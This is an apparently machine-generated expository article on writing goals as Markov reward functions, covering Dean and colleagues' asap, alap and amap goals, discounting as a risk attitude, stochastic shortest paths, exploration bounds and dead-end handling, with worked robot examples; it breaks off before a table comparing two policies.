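# Writing goals as reward functions in Markov decision processes: achievement, maintenance and prioritised goals

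## Background: decision processes, rewards and the proposal to write goals as rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it does not fully control. Each action changes the state of the world with certain probabilities, and each state has a number that represents how desirable it is. Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957 and operations researchers developed it. It is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

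People usually state goals in words rather than numbers. They might want a robot to reach its charging dock, keep a laboratory tidy, or bring the coffee before the mail. In the 1990s Thomas Dean, Leslie Pack Kaelbling, Jak Kirman and Ann Nicholson, then at Brown University, proposed a way to write such goals as rewards in an MDP. Researchers are still studying how much of a goal is preserved when it is written this way.

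### The parts of a decision process

A robot on a floor of six squares is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North row** | a | b | dock |
| **South row** | start | c | stairwell |

A *state* describes the world at one moment; here it is the square the robot stands on. The *actions* are the four compass moves and staying put. A *transition probability*, Pr(s, a, s′), is the chance that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Suppose that a move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, that a move into an outer wall does nothing, and that staying put always works. The dock and the stairwell are *absorbing states*, which the robot never leaves because every action there always leads back to the same state.

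The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the recent past matters, the modeller can include it in the state, though this increases the number of states.

A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, R(s), and is *Markov* if that number doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state. Here the dock earns 0 and every other square earns −1. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a penalty two steps away counts for 0.81 of its size. Boutilier and colleagues give two justifications for discounting. The economic one is that an agent can invest what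 it earns early. The other, which suits robots better, is that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the process breaks down permanently with probability 1 − γ at each step.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. It satisfies a one-step equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ Pr(s, π(s), s′) × V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, so the equation adds the reward of the present state to the discounted average value of the next one. Under the policy that goes north from the start and then east to the dock, the robot reaches the dock from square b with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2. The dock has value 0, so V(b) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × V(b)), which gives V(b) = −1/0.82 ≈ −1.22. The same calculation gives about −2.29 for square a and −3.23 for the start. A robot that stays at the start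 for ever collects −1 at every step, so its value is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy does at least as well from every state and better from at least one. Going north and then east is optimal here. Going east, then north, then east is also optimal from the start.

### Goals in classical planning

Classical AI planning had no rewards of this kind. A goal was a logical condition that is true or false of a state. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe such a goal as a predicate on states of affairs. The planner looked for a sequence of actions ending in a state where the condition held. Any plan that reached such a state ranked above any plan that did not, and shorter plans often ranked above longer ones.

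*Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in the final state, and a maintenance goal as one that must be true in every state the agent passes through. Maintenance goals are often safety goals, such as staying away from bad states.

Under the classical assumptions, an agent needs only a fixed list of actions. It knows the initial state and the single result of each action, so it can foresee the whole course of events and has no reason to observe the world while it acts. Boutilier and colleagues call such a list a straight-line plan and note that, under these assumptions, it is as good as any plan that reacts to observations.

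When actions are uncertain, a fixed plan may not reach the goal. Suppose the robot on the six squares carries out "north, east, east" without checking where it is. All three moves work with probability 0.8³, so it reaches the dock 51% of the time. If the first move fails and the other two work, which happens 12.8% of the time, the robot drives east along the south row and into the stairwell. The other shortest plan, "east, north, east", has the same chances of success and of a fall. A longer plan, "north" twice and then "east" three times, raises the chance of success to 86% and cuts the chance of a fall to 3.6%. But the policy "north from the start, east from a and b" reaches the dock with probability 1 and never enters the stairwell, because the robot picks each action after seeing where it is.

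*Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) reviews several remedies that planning researchers already had for this problem. Triangle tables, from 1972, let a robot recover from some failures along the expected path. Systems such as SIPE monitored for failure and then replanned, often too slowly for urgent situations. Schoppers's universal plans of 1987 contained a reaction for every possible situation, but they could be very large and take a lot of computation to produce. Dean and colleagues saw a contradiction in all of this work, because the planner assumed a deterministic world while planning and dealt with the uncertainty by other means afterwards.

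### The proposal of Dean and colleagues

Their alternative was to put the uncertainty into the model from the start. The designer supplies the transition probabilities and a reward function "specially formulated for a given goal", and the planner computes the policy with the highest value. For example, to have the robot reach a condition p quickly, the designer gives states where p holds a reward of 0, gives all others −1, and makes the p states absorbing. No learning is involved, since the probabilities are given. The reward function specifies the goal, as the logical condition did in a classical planner.

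The 1993 paper by Dean and colleagues was mainly about building a planner that could give a robot a usable policy before a deadline, rather than about how to represent goals. The standard method, policy iteration, computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches to a different action wherever that would do better, and repeats until nothing changes. It finds an optimal policy, but its running time grows polynomially with the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of propositions needed to describe the world. Dean and colleagues therefore restricted the planner to a small "envelope" of states around a likely path to the goal, with a single extra state representing everything outside. The planner then enlarged the envelope for as long as time allowed.

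They tested this on a simulated robot in a building with 166 locations and four headings at each, giving 664 states. In most places, moves and turns succeeded with probability 0.8. In one example, the first envelope left out a stairwell, and the planner chose the direct route past it. Once the envelope included the stairwell, the policy changed to a route around it. Over 620 runs, the method typically found a near-optimal policy before policy iteration on the whole building had finished.

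The 1993 paper discussed goals in only one paragraph and left the rest to later work. A longer version came out that December as a Brown technical report, *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, and in 1995 as an article in *Artificial Intelligence*. In the article, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues devote a full section to which goals a reward function can represent.

### Why not "eventually" and "always"?

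Temporal logic is an obvious alternative to writing goals as rewards. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, two of which seem well suited to expressing goals. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write an achievement goal as "eventually p" and a maintenance goal as "always p". Dean and colleagues thought both formulas unsuitable as goals for an agent.

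They object that "eventually p" lets the agent put p off for ever. A robot that stands still for a million steps and then drives to the dock satisfies "eventually at the dock" as well as one that leaves at once, because no finite delay violates the formula. Ranking policies by the probability that the formula comes true does not solve this by itself, since both robots score 1.

"Always p" has the opposite fault. It requires p to hold forever, which Dean and colleagues call impossible in any real world. Suppose that even the most careful policy carries a 1% risk of losing p at each step. The chance that p holds for 500 steps is then below 1%, and the chance that it holds forever is zero. Since every policy fails, the formula gives no reason to prefer a careful policy to a reckless one. This argument depends on the risk never going away. Inside a model, an absorbing state can satisfy "always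 p" with certainty, as the dock does once the robot is on it, so the objection is to using the formula as a goal for real machines, not to its logic.

Dean and colleagues replace the two operators with three goals that come in degrees:

- **asap(p)**, as soon as possible: reach a state where p holds in the fewest steps on average.
- **alap(p)**, as long as possible: put off the first failure of p for as many steps as possible.
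- **amap(p)**, as much as possible: spend as much time as possible in states where p holds, even if p fails now and then.

All three use the same rewards, 0 where p holds and −1 elsewhere, and differ only in which states the designer makes absorbing. Each of these *primitive goals* is about a single condition, and the authors build larger goals from them, including goals with priorities.

### The reward hypothesis

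Dean and colleagues claimed only that the language of reward functions is "quite rich". Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, later made a far more general claim, the *reward hypothesis*, which states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis was meant to organise thinking about goals, and adopting it means accepting some restrictions on what can count as a goal. For example, a single numerical signal cannot represent a person's view that two outcomes are incomparable, because any two numbers can be compared.

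Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the restrictions in full in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice under risk. The preference must compare every pair of options (completeness). If one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first must be at least as good as the third (transitivity). Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it (independence). For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one (continuity).

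These four conditions already guarantee a kind of reward, in which the agent receives at each step the change in the utility of its history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step t before two different futures must shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. A preference meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents it. The hypothesis is therefore true of goals that meet these conditions, but not of all goals.

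### Two meanings of "this reward expresses the goal"

The hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular policy, with one action for each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for that policy's action and −1 for any other is enough. This shows that it is easy to make a single chosen policy optimal, but it is little use to a designer, who would have to know the right policy before writing the reward.

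A reward function can express a goal in the weak sense that its optimal policies are the right ones, or in the stronger sense that it ranks all policies correctly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a well-known grid world that has a goal square and a fire. A task described only as reaching the goal as fast as possible does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start, although most designers would care a good deal about which happened.

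The six-square example illustrates this. The rewards stay at 0 for the dock and −1 for ordinary squares, and only the stairwell's reward changes. The values below are for a robot at the start, with γ = 0.9.

| Reward per step in the stairwell | Shortest route to the dock | Staying at the start | Driving into the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.2 | −10 | −10 |
| −5 | −3.2 | −10 | −40.8 |
| −0.5 | −3.2 | −10 | −6.1 |

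All three reward functions have the same optimal policies, so they express the same goal in the first sense but three different goals in the second. Under the last of them, a robot gets more reward by throwing itself down the stairs than by standing still. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats the two kinds of agreement separately and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each.

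Abel and Ho stress that the numbers have meaning only in such comparisons. For example, adding 1 to every reward in the table's first row raises the value of every policy by 10 but leaves the ranking of the policies, or *policy order*, unchanged.

The first sense would be enough for most purposes if agents always found an optimal policy, but often they do not. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) chooses the second sense because, when training cannot reach the optimum in practice, a reward that ranks the imperfect policies correctly is more likely to give a useful training signal. The same reasoning applies to the 1993 planner, which was designed so that a deadline could interrupt it before it had found the best policy.

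The second sense is also much harder to satisfy. The robot can move from four squares and has five actions on each, so there are 5⁴ = 625 different policies, and a reward function on states has only six numbers with which to order them all.

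## Reaching a condition as soon as possible

The simplest of the three primitive goals is asap(p). Its reward is 0 in states where p holds and −1 in all others, and p states are absorbing, so the undiscounted total is minus the number of steps taken to reach p. According to Dean and colleagues, the optimal policy minimises the expected number of steps before p holds. This is true without discounting, but with discounting the optimal policy may take longer on average.

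### Why the goal states are absorbing

Suppose a robot has to get onto one of a building's two charging docks. The near dock is one step away, but its catch is broken, so the robot rolls back to its starting point on the next step. The far dock is three steps away and holds the robot. Every move succeeds, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

Without absorbing states, a robot that keeps heading for the near dock receives −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on for ever, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ −5.26. Going to the far dock gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and nothing after that. The planner therefore chooses the far dock, although the robot could have been on a dock two steps sooner. If the designer makes both docks absorbing, the model no longer includes the robot rolling back off the near dock. The near dock is then worth −1 and the far one still −2.71, so the planner chooses the near one.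 Dean and colleagues wanted the agent to go to the "nearest" state in which p holds, "independent of the states that will ...".

Whether the designer also wants the near state depends on the task. It is the right choice for ringing a doorbell or handing over a parcel, where one moment of contact is enough. Charging a battery takes longer, so amap(p), which leaves the environment as it is, would be a better goal. asap(p) does not depend on what happens after arrival, so the planner would choose the near dock even if the robot were destroyed there a second later.

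Making a state absorbing changes only the model, so the real robot will still roll off the broken dock. The policy gives no useful guidance there, because all actions have the same value in an absorbing state. This did little harm in the 1993 planner, where the robot followed a policy only until it had a new goal to pursue.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, use a slightly different construction. A goal state has a single action, which gives a one-time reward and leads to an extra state where nothing more happens. The two constructions agree for a single goal with reward 0, but differ when some goal states are worth more than others. An absorbing state with a reward of 5 gives that reward at every step forever, for a discounted total of 50 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.99, whereas the one-time reward stays at 5.

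### What a discounting agent maximises

Let T be the *hitting time*, the number of steps until p first holds. It is a random quantity, since moves can fail. The agent collects −1 at each of the steps 0, 1, …, T − 1 and nothing afterwards, so its discounted total is −(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). This is a geometric series with the sum −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Taking the expectation gives the value of the policy:

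V = −(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ)

If the agent never reaches p, T is infinite and γ^T counts as 0. The policy affects V only through E[γ^T], so an agent that maximises V maximises E[γ^T].

We can check this on the six-square floor. For a single move that works with probability 0.8, E[γ^T] is 0.72/0.82 ≈ 0.878. The robot needs three such moves to get from the start to the dock, which gives 0.878³ ≈ 0.677 and a value of −(1 − 0.677)/0.1 ≈ −3.23, the same figure as before. The expected number of steps is 3/0.8 = 3.75. In 1993 Dean and colleagues wrote of the value that "its magnitude is the expected number of steps to the goal", but discounting makes the magnitude smaller. The difference matters because some policies rank differently by discounted value than by expected number of steps.

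The robot might have two routes to the dock. The first always takes 10 steps. The second takes 1 step if a door is open and 21 if it is closed, with equal probability. The second route averages 11 steps, so an agent that minimises expected steps takes the first. A discounting agent maximises E[γ^T] instead. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 for the first route and (0.9 + 0.9^21)/2 ≈ 0.505 for the second, so the agent takes the second. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.904 and 0.900, so it takes the first. The agent's choice switches at a γ of about 0.98.

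The reason is the shape of γ^T, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. At γ = 0.9, arriving at step 1 instead of step 10 gains 0.551, while arriving at step 21 instead of step 10 loses only 0.239. Most of the loss from being late has already happened by step 10. For γ close to 1, an approximation shows how large the effect is:

(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) ≈ T − (1 − γ) × T(T − 1)/2

The left side is the discounted cost of a trip of T steps. The right side is the number of steps minus a correction that grows with the square of T. The more variable of two routes with the same mean number of steps therefore has the lower expected cost. The correction shrinks as γ approaches 1. Dean and colleagues used γ = 0.999999 in their stairwell example, so the correction for a trip of 100 steps is about 0.005 of a step. Their claim about expected steps was accurate enough for their own robot, but it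 is unreliable with the same rewards and γ = 0.9.

### When the gamble is reasonable

Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on what the discount factor represents. If the process breaks down with probability 1 − γ at each step, then γ^T is the chance that the robot is still working at step T, and E[γ^T] is the chance that it ever reaches p. A robot with a 10% risk of failure at every step should gamble, because gambling gets it to the dock 50% of the time instead of 35%. A designer who chose γ = 0.9 only to keep the sums finite will get the same policy, even if the robot is more reliable than that.

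Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, offers another interpretation, in which discounting expresses an attitude to risk. Utility theory represents such an attitude by a function that turns outcomes into utilities, and the agent maximises the average utility. If the function is convex, good luck adds more utility than equally bad luck removes, so the agent seeks risk. The function γ^T is convex in the number of steps, T, so an agent that maximises its average value seeks risk too. Koenig thinks this interpretation suits more agents than the usual two, because robots seldom earn interest or face a real chance of dying after every action.

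Some tasks call for a risk-seeking agent. Koenig and Simmons give the example of a robot competition in which the first robot to find the coffee pot wins and second place is worth no more than last. A team whose robot is slightly slower than its rivals should have it take risks. For an office robot with a full day of errands, the average time matters because delays add up.

How low γ must be before the attitude to risk changes the plan depends heavily on the task. In one of Koenig's examples, the agent has five blocks and must build a stack of black, white and black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving one onto another takes a minute but works only 10% of the time, and otherwise the block falls onto the table. The safe plan takes exactly six minutes. The riskiest plan he compares averages 21 minutes, but with luck it takes three. When Koenig's figures are converted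 to a discount factor per minute, the safe plan is optimal for any factor above about 0.39, and the riskiest is optimal only below about 0.01. Discounting at the usual settings would therefore not have changed the plan. The choice between the two routes to the dock is more sensitive to γ because the gamble adds only one step on average.

Koenig shows that reversing the curve to make an agent cautious, so that each extra minute adds a larger penalty than the last, can leave the agent unable to tell better moves from worse ones. Suppose the penalty doubles with each minute, and the agent keeps trying a one-minute move that fails with probability f. Each further failure multiplies the probability of the run by f but doubles the penalty, so the average penalty is infinite if f is one half or more. An agent choosing between a move that fails 50% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time then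 scores both at minus infinity and has no reason to take the better one. Koenig calls such agents "scared". Discounting never has this problem, because γ^T always lies between 0 and 1.

Exponential curves are convenient because the steps already taken can't change which option is best. Since γ^(a+b) = γ^a × γ^b, those steps multiply the score of every remaining option by the same number. Koenig and Simmons point out that for most other attitudes to time, the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already run up. With a hard deadline, for example, the robot should take the certain 10-step route if the dock closes in 15 steps, but if it closes in 5, the gamble is its only chance. No single γ represents hard deadlines in general, so the designer has to add a clock to the state.

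### Rewarding arrival instead of penalising delay

Many researchers instead write the same goal as a reward of +1 on reaching p and 0 otherwise. If the agent collects the 1 at step T, a policy's value is E[γ^T]. The value under the step penalty increases with E[γ^T], so for any γ below 1 the two encodings rank all policies identically. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the policy order unchanged and turns the step penalty's −1 and 0 into 0 and 1. An absorbing goal would then give the 1 at every step instead of once, but this only multiplies all the values by 1/(1 − γ).

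The table gives the values of the two routes to the dock under both encodings.

| Encoding | γ | 10 steps for certain | 1 or 21 steps | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | 0.9 | −6.51 | −4.95 | gamble |
| Goal reward | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.505 | gamble |
| Step penalty | 0.99 | −9.56 | −10.01 | certain route |
| Goal reward | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.900 | certain route |
| Step penalty | 1 | −10 | −11 | certain route |
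| Goal reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |

The encodings differ in the last two rows. Without discounting, the goal reward gives a return of 1 to every policy that is certain to arrive, whether it takes ten steps or a million. Dean and colleagues found the same fault in "eventually p". The goal reward therefore needs a discount to give the agent a reason to hurry, but the discount also makes the agent risk-seeking. The step penalty works with or without a discount, and with γ set to 1 it minimises the average number of steps.

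The equivalence also assumes that the model contains no other rewards. In *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, An, Ding and Du (2024) consider deterministic worlds in which other states also give rewards. They note that designers often give the goal an arbitrary large reward such as 9999, which goes wrong if another state has a similar reward. They derive a sufficient size for the goal's reward. If the agent can reach the goal within J steps, γ^J times the goal's reward must exceed the discounted total of any path that avoids the goal. For instance, if other states give up to 1 per step for ever, γ is 0.9 and the goal is 10 steps away, a path that avoids the goal can collect up to 10, so the goal's reward must be more than 10/0.349 ≈ 28.7. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 111.

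### The undiscounted version: stochastic shortest paths

Operations researchers call the problem with step costs, an absorbing goal and γ = 1 the *stochastic shortest path problem*. The value of a state is exactly minus the expected number of steps to the goal, which is the quantity Dean and colleagues meant. On the six squares, V(b) = −1.25, V(a) = −2.5 and V(start) = −3.75.

Without discounting, though, a policy with any chance of never reaching the goal takes an infinite number of steps on average, so its value is minus infinity. If this were true of every policy, the planner could not rank them. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave conditions under which the problem is well defined. They call a policy *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. They assume that at least one proper policy exists,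 and that every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one state. Under these assumptions, the one-step equation for the optimal values has exactly one solution, and the usual algorithms find it.

A penalty of 1 per step guarantees that the assumption about improper policies holds, since an agent that may never arrive may be penalised for ever, but the goal reward does not guarantee this. For a robot that stands still at the start, the one-step equation with γ = 1 and no step penalty is V(start) = V(start), which every number satisfies. With the step penalty, it becomes V(start) = −1 + V(start), which correctly has no finite solution because the total penalty is infinite.

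Whether a proper policy exists depends on the environment, so the designer cannot guarantee one by choosing the rewards well. The six squares with the stairwell have none, because no policy gets a fallen robot to the dock. Discounting keeps every total finite even if the agent wanders for ever, which is a large part of its appeal. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) describes the convention of setting γ below 1 for tasks that go on indefinitely and to 1 for tasks that end. He adds that nobody has established that a fixed discount suits goals in general. The convention suits asap(p) because the task ends on arrival, which makes γ = 1 the natural choice wherever a proper policy exists.

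### Finding the goal for the first time

All of this assumes a planner that knows the transition probabilities. A learning agent has to find the goal before it can get better at reaching it, and the two encodings can affect this search very differently even when they rank every policy the same way.

*Q-learning* is a standard learning method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In a world without chance, it can replace the old estimate after each action with the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) analyses how many actions such an agent needs before it first reaches the goal. Koenig's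 thesis gives the argument for a simple version of the method, in which the agent knows nothing about the world and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

With the goal reward and initial estimates of 0, the agent learns nothing until it first reaches the goal, because every action earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimates are also 0. Since the estimates don't change, the agent can't tell which actions it has already tried. If it breaks ties at random, it moves at random, and the expected time to the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor where, on each square, one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. To get through 20 squares, it must pick "forward" 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average, and each extra square roughly doubles that.

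With the step penalty and the same initial estimates, the estimate for an action falls once the agent has used it, which pushes the agent towards actions it has not used. If the robot tries "back" at the start, where it has no effect, the estimate for that action falls to −1. "Forward" still has an estimate of 0, so the robot tries that next. Koenig proves that in deterministic worlds where the agent cannot lose access to the goal, the number of actions needed to reach it grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Doubling the corridor from 20 squares to 40 therefore multiplies this bound by eight, while it multiplies the random walker's time by about a million.

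Koenig gets the same cubic bound without the step penalty by keeping the goal reward and starting all the estimates at 1 instead of 0. The agent then expects a full reward from every action and lowers an estimate whenever the result falls short. He proves that an agent with these optimistic estimates makes exactly the same moves on its way to the goal as one with the step penalty, provided both break ties in the same way.

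The step penalty can also fail if the initial estimates are too low. For example, if γ = 0.9 and all estimates begin at −100, a robot that tries "back" at the start raises that estimate to −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. It then prefers "back" to the untried "forward" and stays at the start forever. An initial estimate of 0 works because no action can be worth more than that. A designer who chooses rewards for a learner therefore has to choose the initial estimates too.

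Sebastian Thrun had already shown that an agent which counts how often it has tried each action also avoids the exponential search time. An agent that learns a model of its actions can do better still. For value iteration with known transitions, Koenig reports a bound that grows with the square of the number of states. Replaying old experience does not speed up the search under the zero-initialised goal reward before the first success, because every replayed step has a reward of 0.

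These bounds apply to worlds without chance. When actions can fail, the agent has to repeat them to learn how often they work, and a run of bad luck may make a good action look so poor that a greedy agent never tries it again. Koenig left the analysis of such worlds to later work. Some evidence comes from 1995 experiments in which Dean and colleagues used the same step penalty to test real-time dynamic programming, which learns from simulated runs. Its performance dropped sharply as they added places that were hard for the simulated robot to leave. The robot kept getting stuck in them, and much of the method's running time went to computing what to do there.

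Researchers still treat rare rewards as a hard problem, but they often change how the agent explores instead of changing the reward. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model with absorbing goals like that of asap(p) and give the agent temporary subgoals. In each episode the agent first heads for a state at the edge of what it knows, then tries to reach the real goal from there. To find that edge, the method scores each state by N/(N + 1), where N is the number of past visits, and multiplies the scores along the path. A path through ten states with nine visits each scores 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, so a long path counts as unfamiliar until the agent has practised all of it. In their tests on discrete worlds with sparse rewards, the method beat established alternatives at reaching both the main goal and arbitrary other states.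 They prefer it to giving the agent a bonus for novelty, because such a bonus is often a form of reward shaping and may lead to a worse policy for the original goal.

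## Reaching a condition without falling into a trap

asap(p) takes no account of what happens on the way to p, apart from the time it takes. A robot that has to reach its dock usually has to stay out of the stairwell too, so Dean and colleagues define a goal with two conditions. In asap-maint(p, q), the agent should reach p as soon as possible and keep q true until then. For the robot, p is "at the dock" and q is "not in a stairwell".

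The rewards are the same as for asap(p), but the designer makes the states where q fails absorbing as well. The reward per step is −1 in a stairwell, just as in an ordinary corridor. The stairwell is worse only because it is "both bad and absorbing", so the −1 repeats forever and adds up to −1/(1 − γ).

### The price of a fall

That total is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. Since it is finite, the agent can weigh it against a delay. Suppose a safe route to the dock takes 10 steps and a risky one takes 5, but the first move of the risky route sends the robot down the stairs with probability f. All other moves succeed. A robot that falls never reaches the dock, so E[γ^T] is γ^10 for the safe route and (1 − f) × γ^5 for the risky one. The agent takes the risky route whenever

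f < 1 − γ^5

The limit is about 41% at γ = 0.9, 4.9% at γ = 0.99 and 0.5% at γ = 0.999. The reward function therefore permits some risk of falling into the trap in exchange for saving steps, and the discount factor determines how much. For γ close to 1, an optimal policy accepts up to about 1 − γ of extra risk for each step saved.

As with the gamble on the door, this is reasonable if the robot really breaks down with probability 1 − γ at each step. But a designer who chose γ = 0.99 for convenience has accepted a 4.9% chance of losing the robot in order to save five steps, probably without noticing.

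In the 1993 stairwell example, Dean and colleagues used γ = 0.999999, and a fall had a value of −1,000,000. Saving five steps would therefore have justified a risk of falling of only five in a million. This large penalty also explains why the plan changed when the planner's envelope of states grew to include the stairwell. The planner assigned a value of −4,000 to any departure from the envelope, which included falling into the stairwell while it lay outside. Once the stairwell was inside the envelope, the penalty for falling was 250 times as large.

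A designer can also increase the penalty for falling by giving the stairwell a reward below −1 per step. At −10 per step and γ = 0.99, the limit on f drops from 4.9% to about 0.47%, which is nearly what raising γ to 0.999 achieves. For any given risk of a fall, some finite reward makes the agent take the safe route, but a smaller risk requires a lower reward. If the risky route has a 0.1% chance of a fall, the stairwell's reward must be about −47 per step.

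Another fault of the original rewards is that falling is exactly as bad as never leaving the start. If the risky route is the only one, the robot takes it even when the chance of a fall is 99%, because a 1% chance of arriving is better than none. Most people who ask a robot to stay off the stairs until it reaches the dock would rather it stayed where it was than take that risk. With −10 per step in the stairwell, the robot sets out only if the chance of a fall is below about 9.6%.

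### The 1995 experiments

In their 1995 article, Dean and colleagues tested how well different planners cope with places that are hard to leave. They varied four properties of the simulated building:

- size: the original floor of 664 states, or one of three larger buildings made of copies of it joined by corridors
- volatility: how many actions the robot performs per second of planning time
- noise: how often its moves and turns go wrong
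- danger: how many places it has trouble leaving

Four sizes and five levels of each of the other properties gave 500 combinations. Even the best action in a dangerous place had only a low probability of getting the robot out, so entering one was likely to cause a long delay.

The article compares four planners, all of which ran while the robot was moving. The envelope planner repeatedly searched for a path, dropped unlikely states, added likely ones and recomputed its policy. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) improved its value estimates by simulating runs from the robot's current position. The other two planned a single path, as in classical planning. If the robot left the path, Replan searched for a new path to the goal, while Recover searched for a way back to the old one.

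RTDP's performance dropped most as danger rose. Replan and Recover did better than Dean and colleagues had expected from such simple strategies, because a robot in a building can usually undo a wrong move. They did worse relative to the envelope planner as moves became less reliable and mistakes more serious. The envelope planner needed the fewest steps in most cases, and its advantage grew as the domains got harder, though danger and volatility affected it more than size and noise did. Oddly, RTDP improved when noise was high. Dean and colleagues suspected that the noise forced it to explore the whole building early, which helps in a dangerous building.

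All these comparisons measured the average number of steps to the goal. A robot that got stuck and later escaped lost only time, so the experiments are evidence about planning methods, but they do not test whether the rewards keep a robot out of traps it cannot escape.

### When no policy is sure to arrive

A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as the stairwell. Without discounting, any policy that might reach a dead end has a value of minus infinity. This is not a problem if the robot can avoid the stairwell with certainty from its starting state, because at least one policy then has a finite value. But if every route passes a stairwell that the robot might slip into, a route with a 1% risk ranks no higher than one with a 50% risk.

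Discounting restores a ranking at the price just described. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, review the other remedies and add their own.

One remedy, credited to Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), is to let the agent give up in any state by taking an extra action that ends the task for a fixed penalty D. The average total penalty under an optimal policy is then never more than D. In any given environment, a large enough D makes the agent prefer the policy that is more likely to reach the goal. If D is too small, the agent gives up goals that it could certainly reach. With D = 1,000, for example, it quits immediately if the dock is 1,200 steps away.

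Another remedy is to ignore cost and maximise the probability of reaching the goal. Younes explains that this is the default meaning of a goal in PPDDL, a language for describing probabilistic planning problems. The agent then has no reason to hurry, which was the objection to "eventually p". To give it one, a planner can rank policies by probability first and break ties by expected cost, calculated over successful runs only so that it stays finite.

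Freire and Delgado object that an agent that puts the probability of reaching its goal first will accept any increase in cost for the slightest gain in that probability. In their example, a person wants to cross a river with a waterfall downstream. The further they walk upstream before swimming across, the safer the swim, and there is a bridge after 10,000 metres. The agent always walks to the bridge, even if swimming after 5,000 metres is almost as safe. Freire and Delgado think that a small extra risk is acceptable if it saves a great deal of walking. The example doesn't suit their argument well, since many people would walk a long way to avoid drowning. The argument is more convincing for a robot that risks only a missed delivery.

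Their own model, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), scores each run and averages the scores:

score = u(cost) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(cost) if it does not

The function u decreases as the cost grows but stays between fixed bounds. If K is larger than the distance between the bounds, any run that reaches the goal scores higher than any run that fails. The agent may still accept a lower probability of reaching the goal to reduce the cost, but only within a limit. If the distance between the bounds is 1, a policy that reaches the goal with probability P′ can beat one that reaches it with a higher probability P only if P′/P > K/(K + 1). With K = 9, the agent never chooses a policy whose probability of reaching the goal is less than 90% of the highest available, no matter how many steps it would save.

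In their experiments, Freire and Delgado use u(cost) = e^(−0.1 × cost). If each step costs 1, this is γ^T with γ = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and a run that never reaches the goal gets 0. The agent therefore maximises E[γ^T] + K × Pr(reaching the goal). With K = 0, this is the discounting agent. As K grows, the agent comes closer to putting the probability of reaching the goal first.

### Two policies, ranked by each criterion

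Freire and Delgado compare a slow policy, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000, with a fast one, which reaches it with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The table shows how the two policies rank under each criterion. Each step is assumed to cost 1. Where quitting is possible, a failed run is assumed to cost as much as a successful one before the agent finds itself trapped and quits.

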